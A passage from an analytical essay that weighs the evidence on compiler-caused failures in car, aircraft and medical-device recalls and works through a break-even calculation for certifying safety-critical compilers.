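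A recall notice may not give enough detail to tell whether a compiler caused the fault. One entry is Ford's 2022 recall of trucks that could fail to apply a trailer's brakes. The supplier had found "a potential vulnerability between two instructions within the software", but nobody could reproduce the fault reliably. Either a programmer's timing mistake or a compiler that put two instructions in the wrong order would fit this description. Koopman also describes the list as very incomplete.

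Records of medical device failures are larger but no more informative about compilers. Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons From Medical Device Failure Data*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, analysed 342 software failures that led to recalls. Their lessons concern formal requirements, testing and general quality practices. They chose failures that had caused no death or injury, so their sample excludes the worst cases. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* cites an earlier study that found 1,210 computer-related recalls of medical devices between 2006 and 2011, of which 94% carried a risk of death or serious injury and 64% involved software bugs.

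The FDA assigns each recall a root cause, but its categories are too broad to identify a compiler bug. Of the 58,374 records counted in MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, 5.9% are listed under "software design" and 27% under either "other" or "under investigation by firm". An investigator who found a miscompilation would probably have to file it under one of these categories.

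### Three explanations for the silence

The record may be thin because harmful miscompilations are very rare. The Debian and Rust experiments support this, since known bugs almost never changed what existing programs did. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because some safety projects run into compiler bugs, as the engine maker MTU did. Regehr has also verified compiler bugs that students triggered while writing small functions for embedded boards.

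MTU's experience fits better with the idea that existing checks catch most of the errors. The airliner record supports this too, since tests that catch nearly all the programmers' mistakes probably catch most of the compiler's. Chase offered a similar explanation in 1995, that people who write critical software either test it exhaustively or follow the warranties and don't use the compiler for such work.

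Investigators may also fail to recognise compiler bugs. Regehr suspects that developers often make a small change to a misbehaving program, see the problem disappear and never learn that the compiler caused it. A car company that had fixed a fault this way would report it in good faith as a software error. Some bugs appear only when the compiler copies one function into another, so unit tests of the separate functions would not reveal them.

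This explanation is plausible for minor failures and recalls, which may get only a brief investigation. It is less plausible for a fatal airliner crash, where investigators have access to the software and can spend years on the causes. The lack of such cases in aviation is therefore better evidence about the risk than their absence from recall lists.

### The arguments for and against

Critics of certification can argue from Prokop's figures that if 40% of incidents come from missing code and none from compilers, money for a certificate would do more good if spent on requirements and testing. Prokop also cites Lutz, who found that requirements are the most common source of safety-related software errors.

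A defender of certification can reply that the largest cause of incidents is not always the cheapest to reduce. A team that has worked on its requirements for three years may gain little from another month, while work on a compiler has a clear scope and helps every customer. Nobody appears to have measured what either kind of spending achieves, so this is only a possibility. Also, if compilers cause at most 5% of incidents, even a perfect compiler cannot prevent more than that.

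The defender's better argument is that several different checks protect a product more than one does, since an error that passes the project's tests may still fail the vendor's. This works only if the checks tend to miss different errors. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which several programs written from one specification failed together much more often than chance would predict. Prokop concludes that independent compilers and tools may be worth less than independent requirements and tests. The experiment is weak evidence about compilers, because it concerned programmers' mistakes, which can come from misreading the same specification. But a conformance suite and a project's own tests both use a limited number of programs and inputs, so they share a weakness. A proof or a check of every translation fails in different ways from a test, so it adds more protection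 than a second set of tests.

Critics also worry that a certificate makes teams careless. On its page, IAR tells customers that its certified tools eliminate "the need for in-house validation", but it also quotes an engineer who explains that functional safety means only that "the known imperfections are clearly documented". A customer who notices only the first statement may test less. If a team's tests caught 99% of harmful miscompilations and a little complacency reduced that to 98%, twice as many would get through.

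The reply is that a good kit requires more attention, since the team must check its defect list and follow its manual. Without a kit, the weakly tested brake project described earlier would have had no evidence about its compiler. Nobody appears to have studied whether teams with certified compilers test less than others.

Many companies buy certificates for reasons that have little to do with the number of bugs. Customers ask for them, assessors accept them quickly, and a lawyer can show one to a court. Ferrous Systems advertises a warranty on its compiler, whereas Chase's message quotes a compiler disclaimer warning against any mission-critical use. A warranty can improve safety indirectly by giving the vendor a financial reason to find and fix bugs.

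Market access is a benefit to a company like Universal Signalling, which cannot sell its products without the approval of a safety assessor. But it is not a reason for a regulator to demand certificates, because the benefit exists only when somebody already demands them.

### A break-even calculation

If we leave out savings and market access, a certificate is worth its price when

C < Δp × L

where C is the cost of certification, L is the loss if the product fails because of a miscompilation, and Δp is the amount by which certification lowers the chance of that failure. If certification costs $0.5 million and the failure would cost $200 million, Δp must be at least 0.5/200, or 0.25 percentage points. In other words, certification would have to prevent one such failure in every 400 products. All the inputs here are illustrative, and the purpose is to see which ones matter.

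Fleet size matters a great deal, because a company buys the certificate once but has to repair every car. Sibros' *Software-related Recalls Are Still Plaguing the Auto Industry* estimates that a BMW recall of 14,086 cars for a software update cost between $4.2 million and $7 million, or about $300 to $500 a car. Sibros sells technology for updating cars remotely, so it has a reason to make dealership recalls look expensive. At $400 a car, the required reduction in risk is:

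| Cars sold | Cost of a recall | Required fall in the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4 million | 12.5 percentage points |
| 100,000 | $40 million | 1.25 points |
| 500,000 | $200 million | 0.25 points |
| 5 million | $2 billion | 0.025 points |

Certification cannot remove more risk than there is, and the risk depends on the project's own tests. Suppose the compiler contains 100 latent miscompilation bugs and certification halves the chance that one of them causes trouble in service. The Rust experiment allowed a risk of up to 0.5% per bug before testing, while the Debian experiment measured 0.014%. The table shows how many cars a manufacturer would have to sell before a $0.5 million certificate paid for itself:

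| Share of harmful miscompilations that tests catch | Risk of 0.5% per bug | Risk of 0.014% per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 1.8 million |
| 99% | 500,000 | 18 million |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 180 million |

Certification is worthwhile even for a modest model range with moderate testing and the higher risk, but no car maker could sell enough cars to break even with excellent testing and the lower risk. The break-even point varies by a factor of more than 3,000 across the table, and most of that variation comes from two numbers that manufacturers have not measured for their own products.

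The assumption that certification halves the risk is also a guess. For a compiler such as Ferrocene, which is almost identical to the ordinary one, the reduction might be only 10%, which would make every figure in the second table five times as high. A verified compiler might remove nearly all the risk, which would roughly halve the figures. They are also proportional to the price, so a certificate that cost $50,000 in licences and staff time would pay for itself with a tenth as many cars.

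Aircraft fleets are small, but each crash can cause a much larger loss. At $10 million per life, a crash that killed 150 people would be a loss of $1.5 billion, not counting the aircraft. If tests catch 99.9% of harmful miscompilations, halving the remaining risk would be worth about $375,000 with the higher risk per bug and about $10,000 with the lower one. Both figures are too high because they treat every harmful miscompilation as a fatal crash, when most would have milder effects. On these numbers, a $0.5 million certificate for a Level A system would not pay for itself by preventing accidents.

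The manufacturer could also spend the money on its own tests. A project with 90% detection and the higher risk per bug has a 5% chance of a harmful miscompilation. A certificate that halved the number of bugs would lower that chance by 2.5 percentage points. Raising detection to 99% would lower it by 4.5 points, and the better tests would also find programmers' mistakes. They would be the better choice unless they cost more than 1.8 times as much as the certificate. The comparison changes once a project has 99% detection, because the remaining errors appear only on rare inputs, and more tests of the same kind would seldom find them.

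Any savings reduce C before the comparison. If a team recovers the whole $0.5 million through less object-code verification or cheaper processors, the certificate covers its cost even if it prevents no failures.
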